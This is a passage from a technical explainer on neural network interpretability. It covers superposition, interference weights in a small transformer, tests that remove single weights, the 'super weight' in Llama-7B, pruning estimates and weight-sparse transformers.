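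A negative offset helps with the first of these errors. If the directions have length 1.2 and every output has an offset of −0.45, a single active feature reads 1 and its neighbours read 0. But a feature at half strength now reads about 0.28 instead of 0.5. The offset also makes the errors worse when features 1 and 3 are active together, because feature 2 still reads 0.45 while the two active features read 0. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks used both negative offsets and longer directions. The feature directions also formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, though the researchers suspected that this regularity was partly peculiar to the toy model.

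### Why rare features make sharing worthwhile

Errors of this kind are tolerable if the features are rarely active together. Suppose three independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network with two dimensions could give two of the features a dimension each and output the constant p for the third. Its average squared error would be p(1 − p). If it placed all three 120° apart, the squared error would be 0.5 when exactly two were active and 3 when all three were, which averages 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³.

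The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. If each feature is active half the time, dropping one gives an error of 0.25, against 0.56 for sharing. If each is active one time in a hundred, sharing gives an error of 0.00015, about 65 times smaller than the 0.0099 from dropping one. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch in trained networks when they varied how rare and how important the features were. Most properties that a language model could usefully track, such as whether a text is in Hebrew or mentions a particular chemical, are absent from nearly all texts, so sharing probably gives large models a lower error than dropping features.

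The benefit of sharing dimensions depends on a nonlinear decoder. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of the variance in both, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained. A weight is a linear connection, so it contains the interference that a later ReLU would have removed.

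Overlap sometimes helps. *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly used independent features, but real features often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that the interference adds to the correct reading. If two features with a positive overlap usually appear together, the presence of one raises the reading of the other, which is usually right because the other is usually present too.

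### Virtual weights between known features

Researchers try to get around mixed dimensions by rewriting a network's weights as connections between features. The virtual weight between two features is the overlap between the direction in which the network writes one and the direction along which it reads the other. This solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates, but the problem of shared dimensions remains even if researchers know every feature exactly.

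In the network with three features, the virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. The virtual weight from each feature to its own output is 1, and the other six are −0.5. Copying the features requires only the three weights of 1, but three directions in a plane can't produce those without making some of the other weights nonzero. Any three such directions can be scaled, not all by zero, so that they add up to zero, and scaling the rows of U by the same amounts makes them add up to zero too. This is impossible for the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Someone reading this network's virtual weights would therefore find six connections that serve no purpose.

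Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reinterpreted the 2022 toy model this way in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They call the phenomenon weight superposition and the unwanted connections interference weights, which they define in two ways. Under the first definition, interference is the difference between the observed virtual weights and the ideal ones, which the network would have if training could adjust every virtual weight freely. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone does not raise the loss. The −0.5 from feature 1 to the output for feature 2 is interference under both definitions. Its ideal value is 0, and removing it changes nothing when feature 1 is active alone but corrects the output for feature 2 from 0.5 to 1 when both are active.

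The definitions can disagree when features are correlated. A positive virtual weight that arose only because two features' directions overlap could still lower the loss if those features tend to occur together. It would then count as a real weight under the second definition.

Olah and colleagues trained a network to represent 100 features, each active 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, 100 are real weights that connect a feature to its own output, and the rest are interference. They trained a second copy from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, whereas the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing separately trained copies might therefore help to distinguish real weights from interference, at least when the real weights are this simple.

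In this first network, the real weights were also mostly larger than the others, so a reader could have found them by size. Size is a less reliable guide in real language models. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer model by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, whose plausible and implausible connections overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap by training a network to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for a random matrix A, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. They asked readers to treat all of their results as preliminary, like those a colleague might briefly share at a lab meeting.

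They also describe a case in which one weight serves two features perfectly. A network has to double two features that are never active together, with only one dimension to store them in. It stores the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. Each feature uses the whole weight, so the 2 can't be divided into a part for each.

### A language model written out as virtual weights

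Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer they trained on real English text and computer code. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, about 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation or offsets, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices.

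Tokens need no interpretation, and neither do the model's outputs, called logits, which are one score for each token in the vocabulary before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer of 1,024 ReLU units is harder to interpret because many of them are probably polysemantic. Turner and colleagues replaced this layer with a transcoder, a separate network trained to predict the layer's output from its input using 4,096 features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so they added the error back at each position, which makes the rewritten model produce exactly the same outputs as the original.

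The rewritten model has six families of virtual weights. An input is either one of the 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions in the text, which makes 5,120 inputs. Families that pass through attention have a separate set of weights for each of the four heads.

| Connection | Number of virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| input to logit, directly | 21.0 |
| input to feature, directly | 21.0 |
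| feature to logit | 16.8 |
| input to logit, through attention | 83.9 |
| input to feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| input to input, setting how much attention one pays to the other | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original. The expansion names both ends of each connection, so a reader can ask whether the connection makes sense. It adds no information, since all 331 million values can be computed from the 2.9 million stored numbers and the transcoder.

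A large virtual weight doesn't always correspond to a likely continuation. When the model reads the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, it has to predict the final token "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The other parts of the model are no easier to understand here. The attention heads score the lower-case "ely" highest, and the ReLU layer scores "ATION" highest. The model still predicts "E" because only that continuation gets a fairly high score from every part.

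### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, using a quantity from statistics called Fisher information:

effectiveness(w) = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, p is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the tokens, Var_p is the variance weighted by p, and E is the average over the text. The variance is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output.

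If a weight affects only one logit, j, the formula becomes ½ · w² · E[s² · p_j · (1 − p_j)], where s is the activation at the weight's source. For example, two weights might come from the same token, with s equal to 1. The first weight is 3 and raises the score of a token whose probability is one in a million. The second is 1 and raises the score of a token whose probability is 0.2. Whenever the source token occurs, the first weight has an effectiveness of 0.0000045 and the second has an effectiveness of 0.08, so the smaller weight is almost 18,000 times as effective.

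Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight that affects one logit, the change in loss at each position is

log(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w if j is the token that actually comes next,

and the same expression without the final s·w if another token comes next. Removing the weight of 1 in the example would cost 0.86 nats when its token comes next and save 0.14 nats when it doesn't. The weight is therefore helpful if the token comes next more than about 13.5% of the time. Because "utions" never comes next after "IN", only the saving ever applies, and the weight is harmful.

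The weight from "IN" to "utions" does very little harm, because the other paths already make "utions" improbable in this position. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and leaves upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. Size alone doesn't show most of the difference between connections that matter and those that don't. In this set, the median size is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 1/10,000 of the largest.

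Large virtual weights can still be meaningful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and the strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. But for a feature that responds to French word endings, the largest weights favour tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

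Another feature shows why even an effective method for finding connections has to consider several paths together. The feature is active on line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code, and attention to surrounding code such as "public" and ");" activates it. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but the same positions also reach the feature through attention, with nearly equal and opposite weights, so the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. The direct weights from spaces are strongly negative and keep the feature off on spaces in the same code, while the weight from the line break is weakly positive. A reader who looked only at large positive weights would have explained the feature by token position and missed the role of the surrounding code.

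To see how common harmful weights are, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, and in the middle of the range helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the top one was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Training evidently removes interference only where it would do much damage.

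### Removing the interference

Interference weights are not the only obstacle, because removing them still leaves a network too large to read. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen in training. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. These increases are small, since the model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the tokens. Removing the smallest weights first, regardless of effectiveness, gave much worse results. When only 1% of the virtual weights remained, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance degraded badly.

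Keeping 15% of the 331 million weights leaves about 50 million. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 random weights to find out whether a better ranking could remove many more. They found that 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and the share was still tens of percent when they counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero. They conclude that people would still have to read tens of millions of weights in this one-layer model, and they doubt that any other way of ranking single weights would do much better.

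The 47.6% counts a weight as worth keeping even if its benefit is minute. In the same sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. The 2.43% would come to about 8 million weights, much closer to the original model's 2.9 million. However, these totals add up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Removing many together can have a different effect from that sum, so the 8 million is only an estimate of what a readable version might need.

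A one-layer model also makes this kind of analysis easier. Larger models usually have normalisation, which makes the effect of a virtual weight depend on the other activations. They also have many more paths between any two features. The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so 10 million features have 100 trillion pairs. Turner and colleagues say that their measures, except for some of the effects on logits, do not scale well to the largest models. Their group had earlier seen that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens, but it had not measured whether those weights were harmful. Even in the small model, the transcoder still has some polysemantic features, and the attention heads probably mix several functions. The example of "IN" and "utions" is the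 most secure because it runs directly from a token to a logit and does not depend on the method used to extract features.

None of these removals can be made by changing a single number in the original network. To remove the connection from "IN" to "utions", an engineer would have to change some of the 256 numbers that encode "IN" or the 256 that determine the score of "utions", and any such change would also affect thousands of other virtual weights. Finding that a virtual weight is interference therefore doesn't identify a stored weight that the network doesn't need. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) runs a different experiment, which tests stored weights one at a time.

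### Looking for a better basis

Turner and colleagues attribute the remaining density to the basis of tokens and features in which they wrote the weights. The same model could have many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose each of 1,000 upper-case tokens makes all 1,000 more likely to come next. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million virtual weights, all of which may be helpful. A single "upper case" unit would reduce this to 2,000 weights, 1,000 into the unit and 1,000 out. Turner and colleagues suggest that units for languages or parts of speech might simplify the model in the same way, but they have not found such a basis. Other researchers change the network or its description more radically, by training with most weights at zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), or by splitting the weights into parameter components.

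Some researchers think the existing units are already a good basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the units in a language model's position-by-position layers gave as sparse a basis as features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition. He says that the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 detects a V-shaped contour, which cats' faces and car fronts share, and that other units that look polysemantic grew from one concept into related ones, such as from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

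Cammarata's figures are preliminary. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, according to the long extracts quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*. In a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL, he puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports, whereas his 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's units. thezvi cautions against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too lenient about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. His objection is hard to dismiss because a broad enough description can cover almost any two things. A fairer test would be to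 write a description from some of a unit's inputs and check whether it predicts the unit's response to new ones.

Even if Cammarata is right about the units, their weights could still interfere. Each token already has exactly one meaning, but the connection from "IN" to "utions" still arose because 4,096 tokens and 1,024 units share a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

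## Testing a single weight by removing it

The most direct way to find out what a stored weight does is to set it to zero and see which outputs change. In the exclusive-or network, setting the weight of −2 to zero leaves y = h1, so the outputs for the four cases become 0, 1, 1 and 2. The first three are still correct, so the weight affects the output only when both inputs are 1.

Removing a weight avoids one problem with judging it by its size. In the rescaled copy of the network, the same weight is −0.2, but setting it to zero has the same effect as in the original, because zero times any scaling factor is still zero. However, rotating a transformer's residual stream still changes the effect of removing a given weight.

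A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so researchers use a large sample of text. They set the weight to zero, find the positions where the predictions change most, describe what those positions have in common, and check the description on new text. The check is essential because people who look for a pattern in a few dozen examples usually find one.

### An automated version of the test

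Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated this procedure in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). They run a model on the same text with and without the weight and calculate the KL divergence between the two predictions at every position. They keep the positions that account for 90% of the total divergence and show them to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions. Each description is a short Python function that takes a token and up to eight tokens on either side and returns true or false. A typical function checks whether the token is in a short list. A computer can apply such a function to every position, so nobody has to judge whether an example fits.

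To score a description, they measure the loss with the weight active only where the description is true, and again with the weight active only where it is false:

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L_0) / (L_removed − L_0)

inverse = 1 − (L_false − L_0) / (L_removed − L_0)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

L_0 is the loss of the intact model, and L_removed is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight is kept only at positions where its description is true, and inverse is the share that returns when it is kept only at the other positions. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions.

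Here is an invented weight. The intact model's loss is 2.3000 nats, and removing the weight everywhere raises it to 2.3004.

| Description | True at | Loss if active only where true | Loss if active only where false | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the token is a digit | 4% of positions | 2.30004 | 2.30034 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| the token is "7" | 0.4% | 2.30030 | 2.30012 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
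| always true | 100% | 2.30000 | 2.30040 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| true at random | 80% | 2.30008 | 2.30032 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With the weight active only on digits, the loss is 0.00004 above that of the intact model. That is a tenth of the increase caused by removing the weight entirely, so recovery is 0.90. With the weight active everywhere except on digits, 85% of the increase remains, so the inverse is 0.15. The two figures need not add up to 1, because a weight that acts at one position can affect later predictions through attention. The description "7" fails because it leaves out most of the places where the weight matters.

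The description "always true" gets a perfect score although it explains nothing. Restoring the weight wherever the description is true restores it everywhere, and restoring it wherever the description is false restores it nowhere. A function that is true at a random 80% of positions also scores well, because restoring the weight there recovers about 80% of the effect. The 50% cap excludes both and limits a random function's expected score to at most 0.5.

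Below the cap, the score doesn't penalise a description for being too broad. If the invented weight has no effect on commas, "the token is a digit or a comma" scores as well as "the token is a digit". A description that passes covers most of the weight's effect, but it may also cover many positions where the weight has no effect.

Recovery can also exceed 1. In one of the models, a weight whose description picks out the word "as" had a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. The model's loss was lower with the weight active only on "as" than with it active everywhere, so the weight helps on that word and slightly hurts elsewhere.

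### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared two sparse transformers, trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero, with two ordinary (dense) ones. One sparse model comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The other and a dense counterpart come from *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori's attempt to replicate that work. The second dense model is Pythia-70m, the smallest model in this comparison that was trained on a large, varied collection of text.

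They left the zero weights out of the count and scored each remaining weight's description on ten separate slices of text that the describing model had never seen. A weight passed only if its score was above the threshold and reliably higher than the score of a weight with no real pattern. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used in the test | Weights that pass |
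|---|---|---|
| Sparse transformer for code | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse transformer | simple English stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense transformer | simple English stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | varied text | 0.4% |

Checks on new text ruled out most of the descriptions of Pythia's weights. Out of every 1,000 weights, 120 had a description that passed on the text used to write it, 50 had one that passed on a single new text, and only 4 had one that passed the full test. The first figure is inflated because the procedure keeps the best of 100 candidates, and some candidates fit the original text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also estimated that, with a different sample of text, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights would persist for the sparse models but only 47% for Pythia.

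The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models. Both ends exceed the corresponding rates in the table, so the range must come from a looser count, probably one that requires a description to work on new text but not to be reliable across all ten slices. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop abstract of the same work, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Those figures, like the 5.0% for Pythia, come from a single check on new text. The rates in the table are better estimates because they remove most of the effect of chance.

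The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's share of interpretable weights is about six times that of the other. The code model's 15.0% may be partly due to Python, where a short function can easily pick out a keyword or a quotation mark.

The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test with four language models, the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the tested models stayed the same. Removing a single weight typically changes the loss by between a millionth and a thousandth of a nat, and few weights in a dense model have effects near the upper end. Smaller effects are harder to measure, so some of the dense models' weights may have a consistent role that the test can't detect.

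The result also depends on the form of the descriptions. One weight in the code model makes the model less likely to close a quotation that should stay open. The best function scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting them look back eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. A short Python function also can't easily express a property such as "this phrase refers to a person", so a weight that responds to people would fail the test even if its role were simple.

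### When a weight matters and how it works

Removing a weight shows which inputs it matters for, but not what it does. In the exclusive-or network, removing the weight from x1 to h2 keeps h2 from becoming active, and the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Removing the weight from x2 to h2 or the weight of −2 gives the same outputs. The description "both inputs are 1" therefore fits all three weights perfectly, but it doesn't distinguish the two that help detect that case from the third, which subtracts the surplus.

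In the code model, the same limit applies to a real weight that matters on the Python keywords "import" and "from". Its description gets the best possible scores on the test, a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. But the description still leaves open whether the weight makes module names more likely, makes other continuations less likely, or prepares information for a later layer.

The language model's label for a function can also mislead, because the test scores only the function. One weight in Pythia has the label "technical and structured delimiters", but its function also accepts commas and full stops, which occur in all kinds of text. One of the weight's large effects was in ordinary prose.

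We learn more by looking at several weights together. A unit in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six raise the unit's activation on verbs of speech, three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to punctuation between clauses, and three to narrower patterns. The other 66 had effects too small to measure. The unit's activation is the sum of all these contributions, so looking only at the activation would not show that the unit separates speech from thought by suppressing its response to verbs of thought.

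However, some of these roles come from neighbouring weights. The weight for "would" and "could" failed the test, with a recovery of only 0.27. Its description seems plausible mainly because the weights around it suppress other verbs.

### The super weight

An important weight should be easier to test, since removing it has an obvious effect. The most extreme known example shows that a weight's importance is separate from its meaning. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one weight from Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, leaves it unable to produce sensible text.

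They measured the damage partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy in nats. A perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a uniform choice among six tokens.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

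Removing the super weight cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0.5% on a task that asks for the last word of a passage. It also raised the loss on Wikipedia text by about 5.4 nats, thousands of times more than for the most important weights in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's small models. Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so looking for the largest weight would not have found it.

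Yu and colleagues found the super weight by looking for a spike in activations. The weight is in an early layer, in the matrix that carries results from the hidden units back to the residual stream. It multiplies the already large activation of one hidden unit and writes the result to one coordinate of the stream. The enormous value this produces persists through the remaining layers. One prompt is enough to find the spike, and its two coordinates give the weight's row and column. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and the highest number was six.

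Without the super weight, Llama-7B shifts its predictions towards very common tokens. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, and that of a comma rises about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. These results describe the damage but don't show that the weight contains knowledge about common words. Removing a part can stop a function that the part only supports, as removing a car's battery stops the radio.

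A later paper, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), explains part of the mechanism in Llama-2-7B, where the super weight connects unit 7890 to coordinate 2533. It examines why attention heads attend so heavily to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Every later token takes in an average of the tokens before it, which evens out its activations, but the first token can attend only to itself. Its activations therefore remain unusually varied, and this triggers unit 7890. The unit's large activation goes mainly into a few coordinates, including 2533, and the resulting extreme values draw the next layer's attention to the first token.

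Li and colleagues tested this by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it then attracted attention as the first token does. Increasing the variation in its activations had the same effect, but just making them larger did not. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found extreme activations at the first position in nearly all the models it examined, regardless of the token there, and sometimes at full stops and line breaks. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single coordinate of the input to the layer that produces these activations controls whether they appear.

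The super weight can thus be partially described as acting on the first token, but this explains only part of its importance. Yu and colleagues removed the weight from Llama-7B and restored only the extreme activation it normally creates. Average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity on Wikipedia text fell only from 1,211 to 721. Converting the perplexities to nats and applying Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's formula gives a recovery of about 0.10, far below the 0.75 needed to pass. The comparison is inexact because restoring an activation differs slightly from restoring the weight at one position, but it suggests that most of the damage comes from something other than the effect researchers can describe.

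It's unclear how common super weights are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the published super weights from five models, and perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more in each. They then removed the two largest weights of the same kind from each of five other models and saw practically no change. They conclude that not all models have super weights, but they chose those weights by size and didn't look for activation spikes. Size had failed to single out the super weight in Llama-7B, so this result shows only that large weights are often unimportant. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a related pattern in models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, where a very small number of the sub-networks are pivotal.

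How important a weight appears also depends on the test used. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from the model OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 61%. Choosing the most probable of four answers evidently requires much less of the model than writing text does.

### Estimating importance without removing every weight

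Engineers prune a network, meaning they remove some of its weights, so that it needs less memory and computation. Subramanian and colleagues cite a finding that 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights can be removed without retraining before performance suddenly collapses. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, kept perplexity close to the original for most of the models it tested. Removing weights based only on their size did worst. Falcon 7B did badly with every method, and its perplexity rose from 20 to 86 even with Wanda.

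Testing billions of weights one at a time would take too long, so pruning methods estimate the effect of removing each one. Wanda, one such method, multiplies a weight's size by the size of the activations it acts on. This deals with the rescaling problem, since the product is 2 in both the original exclusive-or network and its rescaled copy.

Another way to estimate the effect of removing a weight uses the slope of the loss. Removing a weight w sets it to zero, a change of −w, so if the slope stayed constant, the loss would change by −w times the slope. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, ranked weights by this quantity. Removing about 1,500 weights chosen this way from the 3 billion in a Llama model reduced its performance on most tests of coding, mathematics and common sense to nearly zero. Removing the same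 number chosen by size or slope alone did much less damage.

Datta and colleagues removed the weights with the highest values of this quantity and, in a separate experiment, those with the lowest. The lowest values are negative, so the estimate implies that removing those weights should reduce the loss, but the model collapsed in both experiments. The quantity is good at finding sensitive weights but poor at predicting the effect of removing them, because the slope at a weight's current value can change as the weight moves to zero or as many other weights change.

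In the exclusive-or network, training has brought the weight of −2 to the point where the loss is lowest, so the slope, and therefore the estimate, is zero. But removing the weight changes the output for the last case from 0 to 2, a squared error of 4. To account for this error, the estimate has to include curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Here the curvature is 2, and half the curvature times the square of the weight is ½ · 2 · 4 = 4.

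LeCun and colleagues used this formula in their 1989 method, Optimal Brain Damage. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) explains that the method assumes removing one weight doesn't change how much removing another would increase the network's error. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon (1992) partly drops this assumption. It removes the weight with the smallest estimated effect on the error, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, and repeats. If a network still works after such pruning, that doesn't prove the removed weights had no effect, because the remaining weights may now be compensating for them.

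### Weights that cancel or replace each other

Removing weights one at a time can overstate or understate their importance. Suppose two hidden units always have an activation of 1 and feed an output through weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel, giving the correct output of 0. Removing just one of the weights changes the output to 5 or −5, but removing both leaves it at 0.

Now suppose two units, each with activation 1, send signals u and v through separate weights of 1, and the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v). The correct output is 1. Removing either weight alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0.

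| Weights removed | Squared error, cancelling pair | Squared error, pair that can replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| only the first | 25 | 0 |
| only the second | 25 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 1 |

Removing one weight at a time makes the cancelling weights look vital and the replaceable ones look useless. The per-weight test might even produce accurate descriptions of when each cancelling weight matters, although the pair contributes nothing. Removing a single replaceable weight would have no measurable effect, so the test would have nothing to describe. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) makes the same criticism of pruning methods that consider one weight at a time, because they implicitly treat the weights as independent.

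Yu, Serra and colleagues therefore choose the weights to remove as a group. They estimate the rise in loss as

½ · Σ_i Σ_j w_i · H_ij · w_j

where the sums run over the removed weights and H_ij measures how the slope for weight i changes when weight j changes. For the cancelling pair, every H_ij is 2. Each weight contributes 25 by itself, and the terms that involve both contribute −50, so the total is 0, as it should be. Optimal Brain Damage leaves out the terms for pairs and would predict a cost of 50. Trying every possible group is out of the question, so Yu, Serra and colleagues start with one selection and repeatedly swap a removed weight for a kept one when this lowers the estimate. Their method did better than the alternatives when they removed a very large share of the weights.

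Even this formula fails for the two weights that can replace each other. When both signals are present, the input to ReLU is −1, so small changes to either weight have no effect. The slopes and curvatures are all zero, and the formula predicts that removing both weights changes nothing. Only removing both would reveal what they do. Pythia-70m has about 70 million weights, which make roughly 2.5 quadrillion pairs. Testing every pair would still miss a role shared by three or more weights.

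## Replacing single weights with units that are easier to read

Researchers who can't interpret single weights can train a different network whose weights are easier to read, or describe the existing network in other units. A different network may be much weaker than the one they want to understand. Describing the existing network avoids that problem, but researchers have to show that the description matches what the network computes.

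### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the share of weights they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates, so training is more likely to keep each concept in one place.

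They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node in a circuit is one hidden unit, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, a program learns an on/off switch for every node. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training text (mean ablation). The program looks for the fewest nodes that keep the loss on the task at 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

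The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one unit is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit as its key and the second as its value. The query at the end of the string is constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its value. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value a single one. The two units and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a reader who started from the weights alone would have 32 other edges to consider.

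Another of their circuits determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. If the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 20 tokens average 0.1, and so does one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a very long nested list with only one bracket, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with two. Both predictions were correct, and the long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar capability. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the circuit diagram, because they could easily have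 been wrong.

On average across the tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicts code equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the model relies on them for that task.

Among models of the same total size, however, the sparser ones predict code worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros do little to reduce the computation. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

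They tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for line endings had a weaker effect. They describe both results as preliminary.

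### Circuits that the full model does not use

In February 2026, Drori repeated the main experiment on simple English stories. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the result was weaker on a third, and the circuits again looked interpretable. But a small circuit can perform a task differently from the full network, so Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful to it.

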